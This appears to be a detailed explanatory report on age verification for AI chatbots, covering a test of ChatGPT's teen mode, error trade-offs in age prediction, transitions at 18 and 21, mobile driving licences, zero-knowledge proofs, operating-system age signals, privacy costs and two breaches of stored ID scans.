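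The Youth AI Safety Institute tried to trigger ChatGPT's switch to teen mode. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts with a stated adult age. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, then repeatedly wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT replied with a remark about how differently people develop "at 13", but it left the accounts in the adult version and never asked the testers to verify their ages.

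A week of testing on a limited set of accounts can't establish an error rate. The testers were also imitating teenagers, and may have been active at hours more typical of adults. But a user's statement that she is 13 is about the strongest evidence a conversation can provide, and it conflicted with the stated age. OpenAI had promised to use the safer version when in doubt. The result suggests that information from the part of ChatGPT that reads and answers messages does not reach the part that predicts age, at least not within a week. Under Colorado's draft rules, an operator that disregarded such messages could have trouble defending its estimate.

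OpenAI disputed the institute's assessment, saying the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

### How the cut-off divides the errors

The same 12% can go with very different numbers of misplaced adults. Take one million accounts whose holders all claim to be adults, and assume that 100,000 of them are really under 18. The software gives each account a score, which is higher the more the user behaves like a minor, and moves every account above a cut-off into the teen version. Assume also that the scores of adults and of minors each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If *d* is the distance between the two averages and *c* is the cut-off, both counted in standard deviations from the adult average, then:

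- the share of minors left in the adult version is **Φ(c − d)**
- the share of adults moved into the teen version is **1 − Φ(c)**

The table compares a weaker model (*d* = 2) with a stronger one (*d* = 3). All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Minors left in the adult version | Adults in the teen version, weaker model | Adults in the teen version, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (5%) | 325,000 (36%) | 79,000 (9%) |
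| 12,000 (12%) | 184,000 (20%) | 31,000 (3%) |
| 25,000 (25%) | 83,000 (9%) | 9,000 (1%) |
| 50,000 (50%) | 20,000 (2%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |

At 12%, the weaker model misplaces about six times as many adults as the stronger one. Two-thirds of the accounts the weaker model moves into the teen version belong to adults, because there are nine adults for every minor and even a modest error rate affects many adults. A regulator who knows only the 12% figure can't tell which model a provider has.

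Adults misclassified as minors are more likely to report the error than minors misclassified as adults. An adult can complain when ChatGPT won't write her a love scene, but a 15-year-old with adult access has little reason to report it. An appeals process therefore mostly corrects errors that restrict adults, and a provider that tuned its software by counting complaints would gradually let more minors through.

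### What a wrong prediction leads to

The tolerable error rate depends on what the adult version contains. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would give the under-18 version to anyone whose age it could not confidently confirm, and that adults would have ways to prove their age.

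The company's council on wellbeing and AI, made up of eight researchers and other experts, unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. The Journal reported that they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find a way to get access. By then OpenAI was planning to allow erotic text but not erotic images, audio or video. It had already missed the December date, and in March it postponed the launch indefinitely. The Decoder attributes this to other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems, so the 12% may have been only part of the reason. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotic content remained.

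If the system mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult today, the teenager gets an assistant with fewer safeguards. With adult mode, the same mistake could have given the teenager access to written pornography. A company might accept a 12% miss rate for the ordinary adult assistant but not for erotica. It could then ask for proof of age only when a user turns on erotica, without having to improve the software.

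Other companies attach different consequences to a similar guess:

- **Character.AI**, whose users talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. It announced that it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona.
- **Google** has one version of its Gemini chatbot for children under 13, whose parents manage their accounts, and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) judged both to be the adult product with extra safety features. In 2025 Google began estimating some American account holders' ages from signals such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watch. Adults can correct a mistake with an ID or a selfie.
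- **Meta** announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, though not to its general assistant. The suspension also covered people who claimed to be adults but whom its age-prediction software took for teenagers.
- **Anthropic** requires users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18. In December 2025 it described software that flags users who say in a conversation that they are minors, after which the company reviews the account and closes it if the user is under 18. It was also developing software to detect subtler signs.

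An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor loses some features until she proves her age, for example with a passport. If Anthropic makes the same mistake, she may lose her account and everything in it, which is a good reason to wait for an explicit statement of age and a review before acting. However, this approach makes it harder to detect a teenager who never mentions his age.

Jonas defended OpenAI's approach in comments to Axios, saying that teenagers without a safe version will go to a less safe product. Based on his institute's tests, Fowler instead wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. But a ban depends on identifying minors as much as a teen version does. The teenagers in the institute's test who claimed to be adults would have stayed in the adult product under either policy unless OpenAI introduced stronger checks, which Fowler also suggests.

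### Turning 18

A teenager leaves the teen version of ChatGPT when a verified date of birth shows that she has turned 18, or when ChatGPT otherwise determines that she is an adult. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic change that the company is introducing gradually. The teen protections stay on until the change happens. The user gets about a week's notice and a reminder on or shortly before the day, and a parent with a linked account also gets a notice.

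On the day a user becomes an adult, ChatGPT turns off its protections for minors and makes adult features and settings available. The link to the parent's account ends, along with the parent's alerts and any hours the parent had set. The user can invite the parent back or accept a new invitation. The user can also turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but it restores only some of the earlier protections.

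A user under 18 can object to the change by starting the Persona check from her settings or by choosing "I'm under 18" when the notice appears. Her parents cannot do this for her and can only talk to her about it. If the protections are later restored, her parents may have to link the accounts again.

This leaves the correction to the person least likely to want it. Suppose a 13-year-old enters a birth date that makes him 15. He correctly gets the teen version, but if OpenAI relies on that date, the protections will end when he is 16. His mother receives the notice and knows it is wrong, but she can't stop the change unless he agrees to take a selfie or show a document, and a 16-year-old may not have a document. OpenAI could give a linked parent's objection more weight, for example by delaying the change until someone establishes the child's age. But a parent could then delay access to the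 adult version for a child who really had turned 18.

### Why 21 is harder than 18

People's habits change around 18 largely because of changes in their lives rather than the birthday itself. American teenagers finish high school at 17 or 18, and many then leave home, start college or take a full-time job. Software can use homework, timetables and worries about parents as clues to age, but a class of high-school seniors includes both 17- and 18-year-olds.

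Little of this happens at 21. An American college student usually turns 21 in her third or fourth year, and her lectures, essays and bedtime stay the same. People who went to work at 18 have no school year that a chatbot could use to estimate their age. A 20-year-old might mention plans for her 21st birthday, which would be a useful clue, but someone who wants to order alcohol can leave that out or claim to have already turned 21.

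*Effects of Age and Gender on Blogging* (Schler, Koppel and colleagues, 2006) describes software, trained on thousands of blogs, that used people's writing to distinguish those aged 13 to 17 from those aged 23 to 27 with about 87% accuracy. The comparison left out people aged 18 to 22, whom software would have to sort to enforce a limit of 21.

The age of an account helps even less. ChatGPT opened to the public at the end of November 2022, so its oldest accounts are four years old. If their users were at least 13 when they joined, they are now at least 17. Account age alone therefore can't establish that a user is at least 18 until late 2027, or at least 21 until late 2030.

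Suppose the average scores of 20- and 21-year-olds differ by a fifth of a standard deviation (again an invented figure). Under the formula from the worked example, a cut-off that let through only 12% of the 20-year-olds would also stop about 84% of the 21-year-olds. Nearly everyone near the limit would still have to prove their age some other way, so the prediction would help very little.

Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* distinguishes between judging that a user is likely to be an adult and knowing it. A likely answer may be enough for a content filter, but where the legal age for buying alcohol is 21, a shop that sells it to a 20-year-old has broken the law even if the buyer seemed likely to be old enough.

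A second change of status at 21 would therefore need a date of birth from a reliable source. OpenAI has one for users who showed Persona an ID, so it could work out when they turn 21. It may have only an age estimate for users who took a selfie, and it has only the date of birth they typed for users its software judged to be adults. Verification makes this worse in one respect, because OpenAI stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified. A 19-year-old who passes with a selfie is permanently classed as an adult, and OpenAI won't learn afterwards when she turns 21.

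The procedure for 18 would also be the wrong model for 21. At 18, ChatGPT removes protections, so it makes sense to warn users and let them object. At 21, a user gains a permission she may never use, and a 20-year-old who received it by mistake would have even less reason to object than the 16-year-old boy. It would be safer to change nothing on the 21st birthday and keep alcohol orders locked until the user asks to place one and proves her age.

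## Documents and digital credentials that can answer several age questions

A date of birth from a reliable record shows whether a user has reached 16, 18 or 21, which a face scan cannot do for people near those ages. Services usually get this date by asking the user to photograph a driving licence or passport. Digital credentials, signed electronic records that people keep on their phones, can confirm that a user has reached a given age without revealing the date of birth, but only if the issuer has included an answer for that age.

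### Uploading an identity document

Software reads the printed text in the user's photograph of the document. It can also read the barcode on the back of an American licence, or the two lines of letters and digits at the bottom of a passport's photo page, which repeat the main details in a machine-readable format.

In those two lines, a check digit follows the birth date. The passport office writes the date as six digits, multiplies them by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds up the results and keeps the last digit of the total. For a woman born on 12 March 2007, the date is 070312:

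**0×7 + 7×3 + 0×1 + 3×7 + 1×3 + 2×1 = 47, so the check digit is 7**

If glare on the page makes the software read 2001 instead of 2007, she will appear to be 25 when she is 19. But the total will then be 29, which calls for a check digit of 9. Since the printed digit is different, the software can ask for another photograph.

A check digit catches misreadings but not forgeries, because a forger can calculate it too. The chip in a modern passport gives better protection because it stores the holder's details with a digital signature, a number that the issuer computes from the data using a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the issuer can produce it. Lueks and colleagues write that reading a document electronically gives stronger guarantees than photographing it. Ordinary American driving licences have no such chip, so a provider that accepts them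 has to rely on a picture.

The checker also needs to know that the document belongs to the person presenting it. Lueks and colleagues list a face-to-face meeting, a selfie, a video of the face, and a video in which the person also shows the document. With a selfie, software turns each of the two faces into a long list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A common measure is:

**s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)**

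Here *u* and *v* are the two lists, treated as vectors, and *s* is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The software accepts the match if *s* reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold stops more people using borrowed licences but also turns away more rightful holders whose photos are eight years old. Unlike age estimation, this comparison is no harder for people near a legal age limit. The software checks whether a 20-year-old using her sister's licence looks like her sister, not whether she looks 21.

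A provider that stores a woman's date of birth, 12 March 2007, can work out that she will turn 21 on 12 March 2028. If it stores only that she is over 18, it has to ask her age again when she wants to buy wine.

The provider may have to delete the date, as under New York's fallback standard for chatbots. Liu and Scheffler reviewed 25 state laws on age checks for sexual and similar material and found that 18 prohibit keeping personal information after the check and five prohibit keeping verification data at any time.

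An uploaded document also reveals far more than the user's age, and covering some of the details may not hide them. The number on a British driving licence, for example, encodes the holder's date of birth.

### Signed answers in a mobile driving licence

A mobile driving licence is a digital licence that a checker can verify electronically. ISO (2021) published the international standard for it, ISO/IEC 18013-5, in September 2021 and now lists it as due for revision. A picture of a licence on a phone screen does not qualify, because the checker has to authenticate the data with the issuer's public key, according to the *Mobile Driver’s License (mDL) Implementation Guidelines* (2026) from AAMVA, which represents the agencies that license drivers in the United States and Canada. The guidelines also cover digital identity cards for people who do not drive.

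Alongside the name and date of birth, the licence can hold a set of true-or-false statements of the form "age over NN". The licensing agency works out the answers and signs them. A phone could calculate them from the date of birth, but AAMVA explains that the standard is designed to avoid this, because the checker would then have to trust the phone as well as the agency.

The guidelines tell each agency to identify the age questions that are common in its jurisdiction and to include a statement for every one. In AAMVA's example, an agency chooses 18, 21 and 65, so a 20-year-old's licence contains:

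- age over 18: true
- age over 21: false
- age over 65: false

AAMVA recommends that agencies issue licences that can confirm whether the holder has reached any given age in a range that includes most licence holders, such as 16 to 85. Agencies decide how closely to follow AAMVA's guidelines, so whether a licence can show that its holder is at least 16 may depend on the state that issued it.

The agency signs all the fields together, yet the holder can show one of them alone. To make this possible, the agency computes a fingerprint of each field:

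**dᵢ = H(rᵢ, nameᵢ, valueᵢ)**

*H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of digits that nobody can practically reverse, and *rᵢ* is a random number that the agency picks for that field. The agency signs a list of the fingerprints. When the holder shares one field, the phone sends its name, value and random number along with the signed list. The checker recomputes the fingerprint, finds it on the list and learns nothing about the other fields.

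Age statements need the random number because they have only two possible values. Without it, a checker could compute the fingerprints for "age over 21: true" and "age over 21: false", see which one was on the list, and learn an answer the holder had not agreed to share.

### A request for 18 and a request for 21

Suppose the 19-year-old born in March 2007 wants to turn on an adult feature in a chatbot. Her licence has statements for 16, 18 and 21.

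1. The chatbot's website requests "age over 18". It includes a fresh random number and states whether it intends to keep the answer.
2. The wallet app on her phone displays the request. She approves it and confirms with her face or a PIN.
3. The phone sends the statement "age over 18: true", its random number and the signed list. It also signs the website's random number with a secret key that stays on the phone, so a thief who copies the message cannot use it elsewhere.
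4. The website checks the agency's signature, recomputes the fingerprint, confirms that the data has not expired, and checks the phone's signature against a public key in the signed data. AAMVA runs a service that distributes the agencies' public keys.

The provider now knows that the licence on this phone belongs to someone over 18, but not whether that person is the one chatting.

Later she tries to order wine through the same chatbot, and the shop requests "age over 21". The steps are the same, but the phone returns "false". That answer proves she was under 21 when the agency calculated it, so it is more informative than a failed face scan. She can also refuse to send it, in which case the shop learns nothing about her age but still cannot sell her the wine.

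A provider that expects to check a user against age limits of both 18 and 21 can request both answers together. If the credential returns "over 18: true" and "over 21: false", the user is 18, 19 or 20, which is enough for the provider to unlock the adult feature and block alcohol orders.

ISO's (2020) draft standard has agencies calculate the age statements for the date on which the signed data becomes valid, so the answers do not change automatically on the holder's birthday. In AAMVA's sample wording for the public, the data lasts 30 days before the phone has to refresh it. Someone who turns 21 the day after a refresh could therefore keep showing "false" for the 21-or-over statement for about a month unless she updates sooner. The delay inconveniences her, but it does not let anyone underage buy alcohol.

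The only errors that overstate a holder's age come from time zones. AAMVA notes that an age statement can be true in the holder's home jurisdiction but not yet true further west. When a New Yorker turns 21 at midnight, it is still 9 p.m. the previous day in Los Angeles.

### When the licence lacks the right age

A checker may ask about an age for which the agency signed no statement. Under the rule in the 2020 draft, the phone then looks for the nearest higher age that is true. If the question is about age *n*, the holder's age is *a* and *S* is the set of ages with statements, the phone returns "true" for:

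**the smallest m in S such that n ≤ m ≤ a**

If no such age exists, the phone returns no "true" statement. It may return "false" only when the licence has a statement for exactly the age in the question. With statements for 18, 21 and 65 alone, the rule gives these results:

| Holder's age | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Over 21? | Over 21: false |
| 19 | Over 16? | Over 18: true |
| 17 | Over 16? | None |
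| 30 | Over 19? | Over 21: true |
| 20 | Over 19? | None |

The 19-year-old only needed to prove that she was over 16, but she also revealed that she is an adult. The 17-year-old is over 16 but cannot prove it, so a website would be wrong to treat the missing answer as "under 16". The published standard (ISO, 2021) kept "nearest 'true' attestation above request" as the title of this clause.

Britain's planned mobile driving licence will include age statements only for 18, 21 and 25, according to *Mobile driving licence*, the UK government's guidance for organisations that want to check it. The statements for 21 and 25 will be of little use for the main British limits on alcohol, gambling, consent and driving, because none of these is above 18. A 16-year-old with a provisional licence could prove she had reached the age of consent only by sharing her full date of birth.

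The draft's clause on age statements does not limit how many a checker may request. If a licence covered every age from 16 to 85, a checker could ask whether the holder is at least 19 and whether she is at least 20. Answers of "true" and "false" would show that she is 19. If the checker repeated the second question every day, it could estimate her birthday from the day the answer changed. A cap on the number of requests, in the standard or in the wallet app, would make this harder. AAMVA instead relies on the holder, requiring apps to show her what the checker is requesting and let her choose what to release.

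Checkers often request more than a single yes-or-no answer. A sample request in Google's *Step 3*, a guide for companies that connect to its Wallet app, includes the holder's surname and first name as well as "age over 18". The ready-made check in SpruceID's *Age verification*, documentation from an identity software company, requests the holder's exact age in years. Google's own ID passes lack that field, so for those the check requests the date of birth and calculates the age. SpruceID then gives the business only the age.

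An exact age is convenient for a provider with several limits to enforce. A provider that knows a user is 19 can apply limits of 16, 18 and 21 today, and knows the user will turn 21 within two years. But using an exact age loses the main benefit of separate statements.

ISO/IEC 18013-5, the standard for mobile driving licences, was designed for in-person checks, where the holder taps a phone on a reader or shows it a code. A chatbot also needs Part 7 of the standard, which covers presenting a licence over the internet. About 20 American states had started issuing mobile licences by late 2025. Legal acceptance is further along than issuance, since Liu and Scheffler found that 13 of the 25 state laws they reviewed explicitly accept a digital ID, compared with 16 that accept a traditional one.

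### Zero-knowledge proofs

Even when the holder releases only one statement, the phone sends the same signed list each time, which websites could use to recognise her. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving to the checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Google built such a system for mobile licences. Two of its researchers, Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, described the method in a 2024 paper, *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA*. The method works with the type of signature that licensing agencies already use, so they do not have to issue a new kind of credential. In 2025 Google announced that it was adding the proofs to Google Wallet, and it published the code.

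EU Age Verification's *ANNEX A*, a technical profile for the EU's planned age-checking apps, recommends the same method. It lists four facts that a proof has to establish:

- The credential has a signature that matches the issuer's public key.
- The credential contains the requested statement, and its value is true.
- The phone can sign the website's random number with the key that belongs to the credential.
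- The credential is within its validity period.

Ordinarily the website would receive the credential and run these four checks itself. With a zero-knowledge proof, the phone runs them and then proves that it did so correctly:

1. **The two sides use the same fixed calculation, C(x, w).** The public part, *x*, contains the issuer's public key, the statement in question, the website's random number and the current time. The private part, *w*, contains the credential and the signatures. The result is 0 only if all four checks pass.
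2. **The phone commits to its private data.** It sends a fingerprint of the data, mixed with random numbers, so it cannot change the data later to suit the questions.
3. **The phone turns the steps of the calculation into polynomials.** If it cheated at any step, at least one polynomial would differ from the correct one.
4. **The website tests the polynomials at random points.** Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the website picks a point at random from *p* possible values, the chance of missing a difference is at most **d/p**.
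5. **Random masks hide the private data.** The values that the phone reveals at the test points look like random numbers to the website.

With a degree of 3 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance that one test misses a false polynomial is less than one in 10³⁸. A full proof uses many tests, but the total chance of a miss stays negligible. The phone derives the random points from a hash of what it has already committed to, so it can send everything at once instead of going through a long exchange of messages. Frigo and shelat reported that a phone could produce the proof for a mobile licence in about 1.2 seconds.

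The website learns that someone with a valid credential from that issuer is over 18. It cannot tell whether the same person visited yesterday.

The EU proof shows that a signed statement is present and true, so proving "over 21" requires that an issuer has signed a statement for 21. A different calculation could answer a question about any age by comparing a signed date of birth with today's date, but the EU credential does not contain a date of birth.

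The EU's version also cannot be used to prove that someone is under a given age. If a 19-year-old tries to prove that she is over 21, the shop receives no proof, so it cannot distinguish her from a 50-year-old who pressed "cancel".

### Single-use tokens and the EU app

Single-use tokens offer similar protection with simpler mathematics. The issuer signs a batch of perhaps 30 small credentials, each with its own random numbers, phone key and signature. The app uses each one once and fetches a new batch when it runs low. Websites that compare records find no number in common, but the issuer could still match a token to a person if a website shared the token with it. Lueks and colleagues cite an Australian study in which people of all ages rated tokens of this general kind the most comfortable way to prove their age.

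Denmark chose a credential with several age statements for its digital wallet. Digst's *Implementing age verification with Danish digital identity wallet*, a draft from the country's digital government agency, describes separate statements on whether the holder is at least 13, 15, 16 and 18, and leaves room for other ages. A 15-year-old's credential would have "true" for 13 and 15 and "false" for 16 and 18. A website can ask for one statement or several together, such as 16 and 18, so a Danish chatbot provider could separate younger teenagers, older teenagers and adults without learning anyone's date of birth.

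The EU's common design is narrower. Under EU Age Verification's profile, the app stores only the fact that the user is "older than 18", with no name, date of birth or other information from an identity document. The profile's sample credential is valid for 90 days, from 20 June to 18 September 2025. EU Age Verification's *Architecture and technical specifications* separates the providers that issue these proofs from the online services that rely on them, so the chatbot company never handles the evidence used to establish the user's age.

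According to EU Age Verification's *Present proof*, users prove their age by opening the app or scanning a code on the website, approving the request, and confirming with a PIN or face scan.

For most European purposes, 18 is the right age to start with. But a 16-year-old cannot use the EU app to prove their age, and an adult cannot use it to meet an American limit of 21. The credential format could carry more ages. *hIDcap Verifier*, a test tool from the private developer Desteba Productions, lets a checker request proof from the EU credential that someone is over 13, 14, 15, 16, 18 or 21. The request succeeds only if an issuer has signed a statement for that age, and the EU profile provides only for 18.

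Deployment is also uneven. The European Commission started a pilot in July 2025 with Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain, and each country can adapt the design, as Denmark has. According to the profile, developers have not yet built all the functions it describes. Revoking credentials is outside its current scope, and it recommends zero-knowledge proofs without requiring them. EU countries must also offer their residents a general digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which could carry proofs of age. For now, a chatbot provider with users across Europe needs another method for people whose country has no working app.

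### Age signals from operating systems

California's chatbot law relies on an age signal in apps that requires no credential. The state's Digital Age Assurance Act, which the governor signed in October 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the operating system to ask for the age or birth date of the person who will use a device when someone sets up an account on it. An app must request the signal when the user downloads and launches it. For devices set up before 2027, companies have until July 2027 to offer a way to enter an age.

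The law uses four ranges, which settle some questions and leave one open:

| Signal | Over 16? | Over 18? | Over 21? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No | No | No |
| 13 to 15 | No | No | No |
| 16 to 17 | Yes | No | No |
| 18 and over | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

Everyone old enough to buy alcohol is in the last range, along with the adults who are still too young.

An app that receives "18 and over" for a user can treat her as at least 21 three years later. If her age range changes from "16 to 17" to "18 and over" while she has the account, the date of the change shows roughly when she turned 18, so the app could estimate more closely when she turns 21. Both methods assume that the same person is still using the account and that her original age information was correct.

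That second assumption is the weak point because the signal only passes on what somebody typed. If a mother enters her son's real birth date when she sets up his tablet, the signal may be more reliable than a face scan, especially if he is around 16. But a parent who hands down an old phone without changing the account unintentionally makes the child look like an adult to every app on it.

A 2025 Texas law uses the same four age ranges but requires app stores to verify the user's age. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, before it took effect. Apple's age-range tool for developers can report whether the user or a guardian declared the age. This lets a provider trust some age signals more than others, though it does not prove that the age is correct.

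### What each method can answer

The age signal separates users at 16 but relies only on what someone typed in, while the EU app uses stronger evidence but only confirms whether a user is at least 18. An American provider that wants one dependable source for checks at 16, 18 and 21 needs either an uploaded document or a mobile licence from a state that signs a statement for each age.

| Method | 16 | 18 | 21 | On whose word | Availability in late 2026 |
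|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded document | Yes | Yes | Yes | The agency that issued it, if the document is genuine | Wide among adults; many 16-year-olds have none |
| American mobile licence | If the state signs a statement for 16 | Yes | Yes | State licensing agency | Only some states, and only for people who have signed up |
| British mobile licence | Not for 16- and 17-year-olds, unless they share a birth date | Yes | Yes | Driver licensing agency | Planned |
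| Danish age credential | Yes | Yes | Not among the ages in the draft | The credential's issuer | Denmark only |
| EU age app | Only for people over 18 | Yes | No | The credential's issuer | Varies by country; pilots began in 2025 |
| California's age signal | Yes | Yes | No, for adults | Whoever set up the account | From January 2027 |
| Face scan | Rarely, for 16- and 17-year-olds | Mostly for people well over 18 | Mostly for people well over 21 | The software's estimate | Any device with a camera |
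| Age prediction | Not in ChatGPT | Yes, with errors | Not in ChatGPT | The provider's estimate | ChatGPT and some other services |

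## What checking several age limits costs in privacy and access

Users who prove that they are 16 or 17 reveal much more about their age than users who prove that they are over 21, which is true of most users. The method determines what else they reveal. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm the age range and reveal nothing more, while a photographed licence also shows a name, an address and a face.

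### How much an age answer reveals

Information theory measures in bits how much an answer reveals about a user. An answer that rules out half of the people the user could be reveals one bit, and an answer that rules out three quarters of them reveals two. In general, an answer that a share *p* of all users would give reveals log₂(1/*p*) bits. The average for a question is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's bits multiplied by the share of users who would give it.

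Take a chatbot with equal numbers of users at each of the 68 ages from 13 to 80. Five of those ages are under 18 and 63 are not, so a single claim about 18 reveals on average:

**5/68 × log₂(68/5) + 63/68 × log₂(68/63) = 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38 bits**

Limits at 16, 18 and 21 sort the same users into four bands:

| User's age | Share of users | Bits revealed by a check at 18 only | Bits revealed by placement in a band |
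|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 3/68 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| 16 to 17 | 2/68 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 18 to 20 | 3/68 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 21 to 80 | 60/68 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.71 |

A full date of birth identifies one day among about 24,800 (68 × 365.25), which provides log₂(24,837), or 14.6 bits, of information. That is about 20 times the average for the four age bands, so a provider that needs to check three age limits has little reason to collect a birth date just to avoid asking again.

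Although the average is low, placing a 17-year-old in an age band reveals 28 times as many bits as placing a 50-year-old in one. But adding limits to a check at 18 makes the biggest difference to people aged 18 to 20, who go from revealing 0.1 bits to 4.5. Most of them would avoid revealing the extra information if the provider asked about 21 only when someone tried to do something with that limit. Using all seven ages in the American rules would raise the average only to 0.85 bits, but everyone from 13 to 18 would reveal their exact age, which amounts to 6.1 bits.

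Real chatbots probably have younger users than this one. If users were spread evenly across ages 13 to 30, the averages would rise to 0.85 bits for a claim at 18 and 1.69 bits for the four bands.

Singling out one person among 340 million Americans takes about 28 bits of information, and a date of birth supplies half of them. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code were enough to identify 87% of Americans, though Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63%. An age band is far less useful for identifying someone, even a 17-year-old, but it becomes more useful when combined with a conversation in which he has named his school.

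### What repeated checks add

As with mobile licences, asking the same age question every day can reveal a user's birthday. Even if a provider asks only every 30 days whether a user is over 18, a change from no to yes narrows the user's birth date to 30 possible dates, which provides 9.7 bits of information.

*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) describes a way to ask people's ages repeatedly without learning their birthdays. Each user picks a random threshold, keeps it secret, and reports only whether their age is above it. The company sees the day the answer changes but cannot infer the user's age. This method would not work for age checks, because everyone knows the threshold is 18.

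Apple delays telling apps that a child has moved into a new age range. In an example from Nonstrict's transcript of an Apple developer session, a child who turns 13 still appears to apps as 12 or under until the anniversary of the day the family first shared an age range. An app that sees the change can tell only that the birthday fell within the past year, which is about 6 bits of information. The change can therefore reach apps up to a year late, unless the user updates the setting by hand. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the tool behaves differently in regulated regions, so users cannot count on the delay everywhere.

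A request for an age check can reveal more about a user than the answer does. If one user in 50 tries to order alcohol, and the provider asks only those users whether they are over 21, a record of the check provides 5.6 bits of information about what the person wanted to do. The answer "yes" adds 0.2 bits about their age. A log of such checks would list who had sought alcohol, gambling or sexual material, and when.

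Checking everyone at sign-up would hide these interests, but people with no interest in alcohol would have to prove their age too. Apple objects to such blanket checks in app stores. Biometric Update reported that Apple compares an app store to a shopping mall, where the shop that sells alcohol checks ID but nobody asks people going to the food court for their birth date. The analogy supports checking age by activity, as long as the chatbot provider does not keep a list of everyone it asked for proof.

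### Who can trace whom

Unlinkability means that nobody can connect separate uses of a credential to the same person. Lueks and colleagues divide it by who might make the connection. With verifier unlinkability, websites cannot recognise a returning user from her proofs. With issuer unlinkability, the bank or agency that vouched for her age cannot find out where she used the proof. The hardest case is a website and an issuer that pool their records, since the issuer knows her name and could match it to what she did on the website.

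| Method | Can websites recognise her from the proof? | Can the issuer or checking firm see where she goes? | Can the two identify her by pooling records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live check by a bank or checking firm | Not from a bare yes or no | Usually | Yes |
| Mobile licence that shows one signed answer | Yes, from the signed list | Not by itself | Yes |
| Single-use token | No | Not by itself | Yes |
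| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | No |

Lueks and colleagues consider the leak in the first row very difficult or even impossible to remove, because the check happens when the user wants access. For example, a bank that confirms a customer's age for a gambling site typically learns that she is visiting the site.

Websites can sometimes link a user's age checks even when each one uses a zero-knowledge proof. A website can check whether the issuer has cancelled a credential by looking up the credential's position in a published list. *ShadowPath* (2026) points out that this position works as a serial number, so websites can use it to link proofs that otherwise have nothing in common. It proposes that the wallet do the lookup and prove the result without showing the position. EU law requires wallets to make unlinkability possible wherever a service does not need to identify the user, but Lueks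 and colleagues note that the simpler age app in the EU's pilot does not guarantee it.

Once a user logs in, her chatbot account links all her conversations, whatever age credential she shows. An unlinkable credential can still keep the provider from adding her legal name to the account, and keep other websites from matching their records to it.

Keeping identity documents with an account is a greater privacy risk for a chatbot than for most websites. A shop's records show what someone bought, but a year of chats may contain a user's symptoms, a draft of her resignation letter and her doubts about her marriage. If she signed up under a nickname, a thief who stole the chats might struggle to work out whose they were, but a passport scan in the same account would identify her. A company may also have to keep chats it promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge hearing *The New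 York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September.

Age checks can also weaken the anonymity of people who never upload a document. A website that cannot recognise returning visitors has to check them each time. Lueks and colleagues argue that this gives the website a reason to push visitors into creating accounts. People who now use a chatbot without logging in could lose that option.

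### Two breaches of stored documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into a customer service system run by a contractor, 5CA. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government ID exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). The intruder also reached names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff, and wanted a ransom. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. 5CA denied that its own systems were involved.

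The contractor used the photos to review age-related appeals, so the breach affected people who were contesting a decision about their age, including adults trying to correct a mistake. A provider that relies on face scans or age prediction for most users still collects documents from people whose ages those methods misjudge, and it has to protect this smaller collection as carefully as it would a larger one.

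The second breach was much larger. On 1 September 2026, journalist Brian Krebs's site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Krebs traced the scans to IDScan, a Louisiana company whose technology checks customers' IDs for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. Staff at these businesses scan licences in person, and IDScan stores the scans in its cloud to help verify later ones.

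IDScan told the Illinois attorney general that intruders had access from 1 April to 2 September and that the breach affected an estimated 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A later filing gave the number as 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). Nobody has publicly explained how this fits with the 153 million scans. Regular customers probably appear several times, but 13 million people would have to average nearly 12 scans each. IDScan did not explain how it reached its estimate.

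IDScan has not publicly explained the cause of the breach. It has restricted or shut down some of the software interfaces that client accounts use to reach its systems, and Whittaker thinks this may be a clue to how the thieves took so much. However they got in, the thieves could steal only data that IDScan had kept. Caesars Entertainment, which IDScan listed as a client, told Krebs that it had stopped using the service in February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts.

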